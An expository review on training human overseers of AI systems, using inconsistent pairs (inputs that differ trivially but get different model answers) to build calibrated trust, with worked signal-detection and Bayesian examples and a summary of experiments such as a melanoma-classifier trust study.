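# Training human overseers on cases where an AI model contradicts itself

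## What overseers, calibrated trust and inconsistent pairs are

An overseer is a person who decides whether to accept, correct or reject what an AI model produces. Few overseers have time to redo the model's work, so they rely on a mental model, or working idea, of when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Showing them cases where the AI contradicts itself is one way to build that mental model. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, found such a case in a photograph of a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Their image classifier matched dermatologists on standard test sets and could recognise the melanoma, but it labelled the same lesion a harmless mole when they rotated the photograph.

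The two images form an inconsistent pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in something that should not matter but get different answers from the model. If the answer stays the same, the pair is stable, as most are. In one set of 101 lesions, Young and colleagues could change the verdict on 16 by rotating or mirroring the image or adjusting its brightness and contrast. The classifier computes a probability of melanoma and compares it with a cut-off, which was 31% for the photograph above. The typical alteration moved the probability by only 1.4 percentage points, which changes the verdict only when the probability is already close to the cut-off. Unaltered photographs can also form inconsistent pairs. Of 79 lesions that clinic staff had photographed more than once, 24 got conflicting verdicts on different photographs.

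Newer models still produce inconsistent pairs, though how often depends heavily on the task. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave several models brain scans from 90 patients, each with one of two kinds of tumour, then gave them the same slices in reverse order. GPT-5.4 changed its answer for 5.6% of patients on one type of scan and 14.4% on another. For MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, the figure reached 48.9%. Models seem much more consistent on written records. In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) rewrote 400 hospital cases in six styles, including anxious, dialectal and very polite, and the accuracy of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and three other leading models changed by less than 3 percentage points. But steady accuracy can hide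 changed answers, because newly wrong answers and newly right ones cancel out. Even when Xia sent GPT-6.2 Astra the identical record three times, its leading diagnosis matched across all three runs in only 95.1% of cases.

An overseer might learn from the rotated melanoma to doubt the classifier on certain images. Or the overseer might learn only that the classifier is unreliable, and may then start rejecting good verdicts along with bad ones. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed lay people almost exactly this kind of example, but few other experiments come so close.

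### Who the overseers are

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two sorts of people who usually act as overseers: experts in the subject, who can judge the output on its merits, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. If a classifier assesses a skin lesion, a dermatologist can examine the lesion too, while an oversight expert with no medical training must rely mostly on knowing how the classifier tends to fail. The oversight expert therefore probably has more to gain from seeing the classifier's failures, and more to lose from drawing the wrong lesson from them.

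The European Union's AI Act adds a further task for overseers. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) reads it, a system's provider tells users how accurately the system should perform, and the users' overseers seem to be responsible for monitoring it against that figure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that developers often build these systems to improve on the decisions of human experts, yet the same experts end up supervising them. It adds that the benefits of training overseers seem inconsistent.

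### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief or feeling that they can depend on the model's outputs, and researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Reliance is whether the person follows those outputs. The two can differ, since someone may have to use a system they trust little, while someone else may rate it highly mainly because it agrees with them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right outputs.

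Reliance can go wrong through over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, or under-reliance, which means rejecting right ones. Both labels depend on how the decision turned out, which can be unfair to the overseer. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, borrows an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. An unsure person should follow the AI, but in the rare case that it errs, following it counts as over-reliance. The labels also assume that each output is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. These assumptions work for classifying a spot as a melanoma or a mole, but much less well for judging a ten-page report.

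Calibrated trust is trust that is high where the model is reliable and low where it is not. Trust can be calibrated on average or case by case. An overseer who correctly believes that a classifier is right four times in five has trust that matches its average performance, but she may not know which fifth of its verdicts to doubt. Average calibration is enough for monitoring a system against its advertised accuracy. She needs case-by-case calibration to decide what to do about a particular verdict.

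### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alarm. A doctor who sends the melanoma patient home because the classifier flagged nothing makes an omission error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, reports automation bias in both novices and experts and concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The review predates today's AI models, so it does not settle the question for them, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that training works.

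Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency of avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. The term comes from experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues.

Reducing automation bias means getting people to accept less AI advice, while reducing algorithm aversion means getting them to accept more. An inconsistent pair vividly shows that the AI has made an error, so it might help an overseer who approves everything and harm one who already rejects sound advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found something closer to under-reliance, although over-reliance is the usual worry. They pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed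 with a correct answer, they kept their own in 80%. Useful disagreements made up 21% of all cases and misleading ones 13%, so people went wrong in roughly 14 of every hundred decisions by rejecting correct advice and in fewer than 3 by accepting incorrect advice. (These figures leave out the cases where person and AI agreed on the same wrong answer.) A course consisting entirely of AI failures would suit such people poorly.

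### Why some researchers separate distrust from low trust

In *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, Peters and Visser (2023) argue that trust and distrust belong on separate scales, whereas most questionnaires treat distrust as the low end of trust. They describe low trust as a lack of hope and confidence, and distrust as wariness, scepticism and an inclination to check. A person can therefore have plenty of both, like a business partner who pursues a deal eagerly and reads every clause of the contract. Their main argument is that lowering someone's trust makes over-reliance less likely only because the person relies less on everything. To curb over-reliance without reducing justified reliance, a person has to hold back when relying would be a mistake, and only then, which requires an ability to spot reasons for doubt. They call the attitude that supports this ability healthy distrust.

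*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) uses "healthy distrust" more broadly, to mean a justified, careful stance towards the way an organisation uses AI. In its example, an insurer uses AI to score customers' risk of future illness and could profit from overestimating that risk, so a customer may reasonably distrust the system however well it performs in tests. The paper also describes a narrower case that fits overseers better, in which a person trusts a system on the tasks it was trained for and distrusts it on other tasks.

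Questionnaires give some support to the view that trust and distrust belong on two scales. One widely used checklist on trust in automation has twelve items, five of them about distrust, and researchers often reverse the scores of those five and add everything up. When Spain and colleagues analysed the answers statistically, they found that trust and distrust were related but separate factors. Peters and Visser admit, though, that distrust has received little research attention and that much of the work on two dimensions repeats common sense without testing it. Experimenters can largely avoid this dispute by measuring behaviour. If healthy distrust exists and is useful, an overseer who has it should reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting many more of the right ones.

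### Telling calibrated trust from blanket distrust in data

Blanket distrust makes an overseer accept fewer outputs, right and wrong alike, without making her better at telling them apart. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and the overseer accepts or rejects each output. The table shows her decisions before training and after either of two hypothetical courses, one that only lowers her trust and one that teaches her to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

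| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76 | 16 | 80 | 0.80 |
| After a general loss of trust | 56 | 8 | 68 | 0.78 |
| After useful training | 74 | 6 | 88 | 1.96 |

Over-reliance fell after both courses. The overseer had accepted 80% of the wrong outputs, and this dropped to 40% after one course and 30% after the other. Both courses look successful by this measure, but the first raised under-reliance, the share of right outputs the overseer rejected, from 5% to 30%, while the second raised it only from 5% to 7.5%. Researchers therefore need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance to tell whether a course worked. Yet of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

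The last column measures discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, separately from the general readiness to accept. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to the monitoring of AI systems, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, propose it for testing how well job candidates check an AI's work. The formula is

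d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted).

The function z turns a share into a distance along a bell curve. It gives the number of standard deviations from the middle at which that share of the curve lies behind you: 0 for a share of 50%, about +1 for 84%, about −1 for 16%. For the three rows of the table:

- before training, z(0.95) − z(0.80) = 1.645 − 0.842 ≈ 0.80
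- after a general loss of trust, z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78
- after useful training, z(0.925) − z(0.30) = 1.440 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.96

Subtracting the percentage of wrong outputs the overseer accepts from the percentage of right ones is misleading. That gap doubles from 15 points to 30 after she loses trust, which would suggest that she had learned something. In the theory, every output gives her an impression of soundness. The impressions from right outputs form one bell curve, those from wrong outputs form another of equal width a little lower down, and she accepts any output whose impression is above her cut-off. Before training, the cut-off is so low that she accepts nearly everything, so both percentages are high and close together. Losing trust moves the cut-off up towards the middle, where the same two curves produce a wider gap. Useful training moves the curves themselves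 further apart, and d′ is the distance between their centres. This explanation assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which may not be true of real overseers.

A second measure, c, gives the position of the cut-off. It is minus half the sum of the two z values, and a negative c means the overseer leans towards accepting. In the example, c goes from −1.24 to −0.14 after the loss of trust, and to −0.46 after useful training.

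Before training, the overseer makes 80 correct decisions, the same number she would make by approving everything without looking. After the loss of trust, she makes fewer. Whether she is then a worse overseer depends on the stakes. She catches 8 more errors but rejects 20 more good outputs, which is worthwhile if missing a melanoma is more than two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary second look. But a hospital could get the same effect without inconsistent pairs by telling staff to be stricter. The useful course is better than the loss of trust whatever the stakes, because she catches more errors and rejects fewer good outputs.

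With only 20 wrong outputs, each d′ in the table has a standard error of between 0.3 and 0.4, so for a single overseer even the rise from 0.80 to 1.96 is only about two standard errors of the difference. If an overseer accepts all 80 right outputs, z is infinite, so analysts commonly add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total before computing it.

An overseer may also accept a right output simply because she had already reached the same answer, which shows skill at the task but is weak evidence that she can judge the model. Berger and colleagues therefore counted only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. In their pooled data, people accepted 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which means people discriminated weakly between right and wrong advice and leaned towards rejecting it. To calculate such rates for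 each overseer, an experimenter has to record the overseer's own answer before she sees the model's.

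## What an inconsistent pair shows about a model and what a learner should conclude

One of the classifier's two verdicts on the rotated melanoma must be wrong. A trainee can know this without a biopsy, so inconsistent pairs are an easy way to find proven errors. If a question has more than two possible answers, both of the model's answers may be wrong. Her other conclusions should depend on why the answer changed and how someone chose this pair for her.

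### Which changes should leave the answer alone

Whether a change to the input should affect a model's answer depends on the question. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, questions about rotated images. Rotation should not affect the answer to "Is there an elephant in the room?", but it can rightly affect the answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" The answers changed more often on questions about position, as they should, but they also changed on a considerable number of questions that rotation should not affect. Only the quesions in this last group produce inconsistent pairs.

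Trainers also need to check that both wordings of a question mean the same thing. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) made small edits to yes/no questions, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" A model that answers no to the first and yes to the second is right both times. Hong and Roth were testing whether people could predict a model's answers, so they had no reason to keep the meaning fixed. But a trainer who used their edits to demonstrate inconsistency would teach people to doubt a model for giving correct answers.

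It is sometimes hard to tell whether a change to the input should change a model's answer. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a skin classifier whose melanoma probability for one lesion varied widely when the researchers repainted the surrounding skin in other tones. The lesion stayed the same, which suggests that the probability should too, but melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, so a dermatologist might reasonably revise her estimate as well. Similarly, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) point out in *PSF-Med* that an ambiguous shadow on a chest X-ray may justify different answers to "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?"

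### Telling sensitivity to the input from random variation

A changed answer may also have nothing to do with the change in the input. A language model usually picks its words at random according to probabilities it computes, so it can approve an insurance claim and then reject the identical claim. Setting its temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which hosted models' answers varied even with settings that should have made them deterministic.

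Suppose a researcher writes each of two claims in two wordings, A and B, and runs the insurer's model 20 times on each wording.

| | Approvals, wording A | Approvals, wording B | Chance that one run of each wording disagree | Chance that two runs of the same wording disagree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 62% | 32% |
| Second claim | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 51% | 49% |

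On the first claim, the approval rates differ by 55 percentage points, more than four times the standard error of the difference. If the wording had no effect, a gap this wide would occur less than once in a thousand experiments (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.0008), so the model is sensitive to the wording. On the second claim, the rates differ by 15 points, slightly less than one standard error, and chance would produce such a gap about half the time (p = 0.53). There may still be a small effect, but if the true rates were 60% and 45%, the researcher would need about 170 runs of each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

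A trainer looking for inconsistent pairs would probably run each wording only once. On the second claim, this would produce an "inconsistent pair" 51% of the time (0.60 × 0.55 for an approval under A and a rejection under B, plus 0.40 × 0.45 for the reverse). But two runs of the same wording would disagree almost as often. In general, if the two approval rates are p and q, runs of different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), while runs of the same wording disagree, on average, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference, (p − q)², is the disagreement added by changing the wording. It is about 0.30 for the first claim and 0.02 for the second.

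*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) made this kind of subtraction for GPT-4.1 as it judged which of two other models had answered each of 500 prompts better. Rerunning the judge at temperature zero changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Adding a description of the task as coding assistance changed the outcome on 23.3%, but only 3.8 percentage points of this exceeded what reruns produced by themselves. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, while also dropping some other instructions, changed it on 41.6%, of which 28.2 points remained after the subtraction. The random changes were mostly on close contests. Rerunning the judge changed the outcome 43.4% of the time where a separate run had ended in a tie, compared with about 5% where that run had shown a strong preference.

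How much of the variation is random differs greatly from task to task. For models that score a robot's progress from video frames, wording matters far more than chance. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.52 across paraphrases of an instruction and only 0.09 across repeated calls with the same one. By contrast, *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that when those two models answered questions about H5N1 bird flu, rewording a question added no variation beyond what repeating it produced. Some models hardly vary at all. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a rerun of a small decision model in which none of 2,294 decisions changed, so a trainer could safely run each input to that model once.

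Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, used two controls that would suit a training course well. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 clinical dilemmas, running every version ten times. As a first control, they repeated each dilemma unchanged, and the models departed from their usual recommendation in 3% of runs. When they reworded a phrase, the figure stayed below 9%, which was not statistically distinguishable from 3%. Because a model could be perfectly consistent by ignoring what it reads, they reversed the meaning of a phrase as a second control, for instance by making the patient prefer the other treatment, and the recommendations changed far more often.

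### How researchers make pairs and how often the answers change

Researchers usually make question pairs by having one language model write paraphrases and then having models check them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a second, smaller model tested whether each version implied the other. Human annotators looked at about 1,250 of the resulting pairs and agreed in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, that both questions asked the same thing. For questions about chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan set a stricter standard, requiring the original and the paraphrase to have the same yes/no answer for every possible X-ray. GPT-5-mini applied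 this test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with it on 458 of 500 pairs.

The few faulty paraphrases that pass such checks are more likely than sound ones to change a model's answer, so they make up a larger share of the inconsistent pairs than of all pairs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 paraphrases alter the meaning, and a model changes its answer on half of those and on 10% of the 950 sound ones. That gives 25 changed answers from faulty paraphrases and 95 from sound ones. Faulty paraphrases then account for 5% of all pairs but 21% of the pairs a trainer would collect as examples of inconsistency. A person should therefore recheck every pair that goes into a course, even if automatic checks were good enough for estimating an average.

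*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased questions about what a model would protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. It selected the paraphrases carefully, dropping any that either of two automatic judges rejected and never using the tested models' answers to choose among them. On 262 questions, it found no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models.

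Images are easier, since software can alter them by a measured amount. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made pictures slightly lighter or darker, recompressed them or added smudges like those on a dirty lens. Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted a picture sideways by two pixels, and a model stopped detecting two monarch butterflies in it. A third method is the minimal edit, which replaces one element and keeps everything else fixed. Chandak and colleagues did this by splitting each dilemma into a fixed frame and a few replaceable phrases, so any reliable change in the answer had only one possible cause.

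The table gives some recent rates. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have newer successors, but they are the most recent models here.

| Source | Models | Change to the input | How often answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | One phrase of a clinical dilemma reworded | Under 9% of runs |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Science picture made lighter or darker, up to 15 versions | 9.6% of questions |
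| Jung and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 21.7% of questions |
| Sadanandan and Behzadan | Nine models, most of them medical | Question about a chest X-ray reworded | 3% to 37%, depending on the model |
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Factual question reworded several times | 29.7% of questions got conflicting grades |

These figures are not comparable, mainly because the researchers counted different things. If one changed answer is enough to mark a question as unstable, testing more versions of each question will mark more questions as unstable. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern as paraphrases were added one at a time. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests of five open models, between 4% and 9% of individual alterations changed the answer, but for between 23% and 52% of images, at least one of 27 alterations changed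 it.

The same arithmetic makes the figure for GPT-5.5 less alarming. If each altered picture independently had a 0.7% chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of 15 would change it is 1 − 0.993¹⁵, or about 10%. Some of those changes may also be random, because Jung and colleagues compared single answers from the two closed models. "This model contradicts itself on one question in ten" and "a slight change in lighting alters one answer in 150" could therefore describe the same model. The difference matters to a trainer because an overseer who sees each picture once needs something closer to the second figure.

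### What people can learn from a contrast

Teaching with two nearly identical cases has a long history in AI and psychology. In the 1970s Patrick Winston of MIT described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes built of blocks. Murdock (1997) summarises the main lesson of that work as the power of a carefully selected set of positive and negative examples. Winston explains the method in a lecture, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Learning*. The teacher first shows the program an arch, in which two uprights support a crosspiece. The teacher then shows it a near miss, which has the same blocks without the support, and says that this is not an arch. Only the support has changed, so the program learns from this single example that support is essential. It learns that the uprights must not touch from one more near miss, in which they do.

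People seem to benefit from contrasts too, especially if an explanation follows. Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, asked students to invent graphs for simplified data from classic psychology experiments before hearing a lecture. These students learned more from the lecture than others who had first summarised a chapter on the experiments. Schwartz and Bransford argue that comparing cases helps learners notice distinctions, which prepares them to understand the explanation. Baker, Corbett and Koedinger, in *Learning to Distinguish Between Representations of Data*, combined comparison and explanation in a tutoring program for students who drew graphs that looked like scatterplots but contained the information of a bar chart.

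An overseer has to learn the concept "inputs that this model gets right". An inconsistent pair is a near miss for that concept, since the model gets only one of the two inputs right and they differ by only a small change. But a near miss works because the learner can see what changed. Winston's program would have learned nothing from two drawings that looked identical to it if only one was labelled an arch.

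When Sadanandan and Behzadan changed "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" or a similar phrasing, 25% to 35% of answers changed, compared with 6% to 8% when they only substituted a synonym. A radiologist who had seen several such pairs could learn to phrase her questions in a standard way. In *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) let machine-learning experts alter a three-dimensional model of a dog and watch how an image classifier responded. Without the surface texture, the classifier labelled the dog a piggy bank. The experts used such changes to form hypotheses about the classifier's weaknesses, and the researchers then tested some of these on other images and classifiers. A course for overseers would also need to test hypotheses on new cases, because one pair usually fits several rules, most of which will be wrong.

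The rotated melanoma is a much poorer lesson. A skin lesion has no right way up, so an overseer looking at one photograph cannot tell whether it is the "rotated" one. She can see the difference only by comparing the two photographs, and at work she will normally have one. With the two-pixel shift, she could not see the difference even if she had both. Sampling noise is the worst case because the visible difference may be irrelevant. A trainee who saw the second insurance claim approved once and rejected once would naturally blame the wording and go on to apply a false rule.

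A trainee may still learn something if the flips share a visible feature, even when the change within each pair is invisible. When Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted images sideways, at least one shift changed the answer on 31% of questions about counting objects but on only 14% of questions about the general scene. A trainee can easily recognise a counting question. Jung and colleagues found that a question on which one small open model flipped was also much more likely to flip Claude Opus 4.8 (an odds ratio of 5.2), so fragility seems to depend partly on the input. But to tell whether counting questions are unusually fragile or just common, the trainee has to compare the inconsistent pairs with stable pairs that went through the same alteration.

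A cruder way to generalise is by resemblance. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, whose training experiments are described later, model the learner as judging each new case by the most similar example she has seen. This would work well if the AI's errors cluster among inputs that look alike to her, but badly if those inputs are alike only in the AI's internal representation.

The learner also can't count on the model's confidence to reveal fragile cases. Yorke's random changes clustered near ties, which suggests that a low margin should be a good warning, but Jung and colleagues found that the margin on the original picture barely predicted whether an altered one would change the answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied what happens when a user pushes back against an answer, and their results lie between the two. The effects grew several-fold near a model's decision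 boundary, but answers the model was certain of still made up about half of the total in the most affected cases.

An overseer could instead learn a procedure, which is to alter the input herself and ask again. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that one model was right on 91% of the questions where no change of image, phrasing or language altered its answer, against 78.7% overall. Since 43% of questions were stable in this sense, it must have been right on about 69% of the rest. This is useful information about which outputs to doubt, and it does not require her to recognise any feature. (It also raises the question of why software shouldn't do it for her.)

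A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared two versions of MedGemma on whether an X-ray showed a given finding. When they reworded the question, the larger version changed its answer in 9.4% of tests and the smaller one in 18.2%. But when they replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, the larger version gave the same answer as before on 85% of questions, and the smaller one on 66.4%. Some of the larger version's consistency probably came from not using the image. A trainee who learns to accept any answer that stays the same after rewording would therefore approve answers that don't depend on the X-ray.

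### Why a set of pairs can make a good model look bad

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. In one weak region of 100 cases, say blurred photographs, it is right on only 50, and elsewhere it is right on 850 of 900. A trainee starts with an accurate estimate of the model's overall performance, which we represent as a Beta(18, 2) distribution. She is about as sure of it as if she had already seen the model give 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Her estimate is 18/20, or 0.90, and each further answer she sees adds one to the count of right or wrong answers.

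The course then shows her ten inconsistent pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. If she takes these 20 answers for a random sample of the model's work, her estimate becomes

(18 + 10) / (20 + 20) = 28/40 = 0.70.

Her arithmetic is fine, but her assumption is wrong. An inconsistent pair on a yes/no question always contains one right answer and one wrong one, whether the model errs once in ten cases or once in ten thousand. The score within the pairs therefore carries no information about the model's accuracy. If she knew how the trainer had chosen them, she would keep her estimate at 0.90. (Real people may update more or less than this, which is a matter for later experiments.)

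The mistake does harm if she acts on it. In this example, she is right 80% of the time when she decides alone, both in the weak region and elsewhere.

| What she does | Errors in the weak region (100 cases) | Errors elsewhere (900 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the model | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Never relies on it | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Relies on it outside the weak region only | 20 | 50 | 70 |

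Before the course, the overseer thought the model was more accurate than she was, so she followed it and made 100 errors. Now she thinks it is less accurate, so she decides every case herself and makes 200. Ten pairs are more than enough to change her mind, since her estimate of the model's accuracy falls below her own 0.80 after four. An overseer with the same estimate but ten times as much experience, Beta(180, 20), would need 34 pairs. Beginners are therefore most at risk, and they are also the people most likely to take the course.

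The same ten pairs can help her if she knows what kind of input they involve. Suppose all ten show blurred photographs, and she keeps one estimate of the model's accuracy for those and another for everything else, both starting at Beta(18, 2). The estimate for blurred photographs falls to 0.70 and the other stays at 0.90. Her own accuracy lies between the two, so she relies on the model everywhere except on blurred photographs, and her errors fall to 70.

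She doesn't need to draw the boundary of the weak region perfectly. Each case outside it that she needlessly decides alone adds about 0.14 errors on average, which is her 20% error rate minus the model's 5.6%. Knowing the weak region prevents 30 errors, so she can needlessly decide about 207 cases alone before the course leaves her worse off than blind reliance. The benefit also depends on her being better than the model where it is weak. If blur reduces her accuracy to 50% as well, knowing the weak region prevents no errors.

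A course of this kind should therefore give the model's overall accuracy and its accuracy in the weak region. The pairs cannot supply either figure, because they would show one right answer in two even if the model were right on 95% of blurred photographs, in which case the trainee should follow it there too. The course should also say how hard the trainer had to look for the examples, because a trainee cannot tell this from the examples alone. Jung and colleagues ran 27,478 searches for a pair of altered pictures, one that changed a model's answer and one that did not, and 16,236 of the searches failed. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested GPT-5-mini only on the 500 questions that had tripped up the most models, so the 19.3% of answers it changed on one dataset does not show how often it would change its answers to ordinary questions.

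The course should also include stable pairs, with both blurred and sharp photographs, so that the learner can see what distinguishes the cases where the model is unreliable. A few should show the model giving the same wrong answer twice, so that she does not mistake consistency for accuracy. Showing stable pairs in realistic proportion is rarely practical. If one pair in ten is inconsistent, ten inconsistent pairs call for ninety stable ones, and few trainees will sit through that many. The course therefore has to convey the true rate of inconsistency partly by stating it, though a number may make less impression on her than ten vivid failures.

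## Experiments that showed people a model contradicting itself

An overseer can see a model contradict itself in a course, before she judges other outputs, or in the output she is judging. Only the first is training, and of the experiments in this section, only the one by Ventura and colleagues tried it. In the others, people saw conflicting answers to the question they were working on. Those experiments cannot show whether people apply what they learned to new cases, but most of them recorded whether people followed the model, which Ventura and colleagues did not.

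### Distorted skin images shown before the task

In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues recruited 418 adults in the UK, each of whom rated 15 predictions by a melanoma classifier. For each lesion, the screen showed the photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a score for how closely the image resembled the classifier's training data, and a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. Before the task, everyone learned how to read this display, and the researchers randomly split them into five groups. The first group saw no examples. The second saw two predictions in which the classifier was confident, the third saw two in which it was unsure, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth saw what the fourth saw and also learned, with examples, that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can greatly change the prediction even though the lesion is the same.

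The table gives each group's average trust rating over the 15 cases, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Examples before the task | Average trust | Compared with the last group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | −6.3 |
| Two confident predictions | 69.8 | −3.3 |
| Two unsure predictions | 71.3 | −1.8 |
| One of each | 71.2 | −1.9 |
| One of each, plus distorted images | 73.1 | |

People who had seen the classifier contradict itself trusted it 6.3 points more than people who had seen no examples, which is the only statistically significant difference in the last column. But these two groups differed in more than the distorted images, so the best comparison is with the fourth group, which received everything except the distortions. The fourth group's average was 1.9 points lower than that of the people who saw the contradictions, with a standard error of 2.3, so the effect of adding the distorted images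 was probably between a loss of 3 points of trust and a gain of 7. That rules out a large general loss of trust, at least from a demonstration this brief. It also suggests that most of the 6.3-point rise came from the ordinary examples. Perhaps people trusted the system more because the researchers were open about it, though the experiment did not test this.

The explanation may be that the lesson was hardly relevant to the task. The researchers had not distorted the 15 test photographs of lesions, so participants who had learned to be wary of blurred images had little reason to lower their ratings. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the fifth group averaged 3.99 out of 5 on two questions that checked whether the message had registered, while the others averaged 3.40.

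The researchers wanted to know whether people's judgements track a model's performance, so for each case they asked participants how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. Participants barely distinguished between these questions (the correlations were 0.87 or higher). The only bonus went to those who best estimated the classifier's accuracy over the 15 cases. Participants never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the results concern trust and don't directly measure reliance.

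The study defined calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the classifier's performance. The researchers measured that performance in six ways, including the classifier's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the 15 cases the participant saw. This measures calibration only on average, so if the classifier was right on 11 of the 15 cases (73%), a participant who rated every case 73 would be perfectly calibrated. Another participant might rate each right prediction 90 and each wrong one 30. She would average 74 and score almost the same, but she would be a far better overseer. The published analysis does not distinguish between these two participants. The data are public, so someone could check whether the fifth group's ratings separated right predictions from wrong ones better than the fourth group's did.

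The distorted images had no clear effect even on average calibration. The fifth group's trust ratings differed significantly from those of the no-example group on three of the six benchmarks, but this may only reflect the fifth group's higher ratings. The fifth group's ratings did not differ significantly from the fourth group's on any benchmark.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encountered mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated the trust ratings were, and the examples explained only another 3%. Part of this gap comes from how calibration is calculated. If everyone rated every case 70, a participant would be perfectly calibrated if the classifier was right on 70% of their set, and off by 20 points if it was right on 50%. The set would then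 explain all the variation in calibration even though nobody had noticed anything about the classifier. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the examples another 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

The researchers also did not find that calibration improved with practice. Average trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was not significant once the analysis accounted for the five groups. Participants saw only fifteen cases and never learned which predictions were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that the lack of feedback matters. Its participants relied heavily on a language model from the first question (83% of the time in one experiment), and without feedback on the true answers they did not significantly adjust their reliance to the model's ability. An inconsistent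 pair can supply some of this feedback, but Ventura and colleagues' participants saw such pairs only before they started.

### Several answers to the same question

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied contradictions between a model's responses to the same input. They asked 252 people in the US and the UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer was the UK. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 until it had written one passage naming the UK and another naming Germany, then edited and paraphrased these to make three passages for each answer. After giving their own answer, participants read one, two or three passages, which sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted, and took a short reading test.

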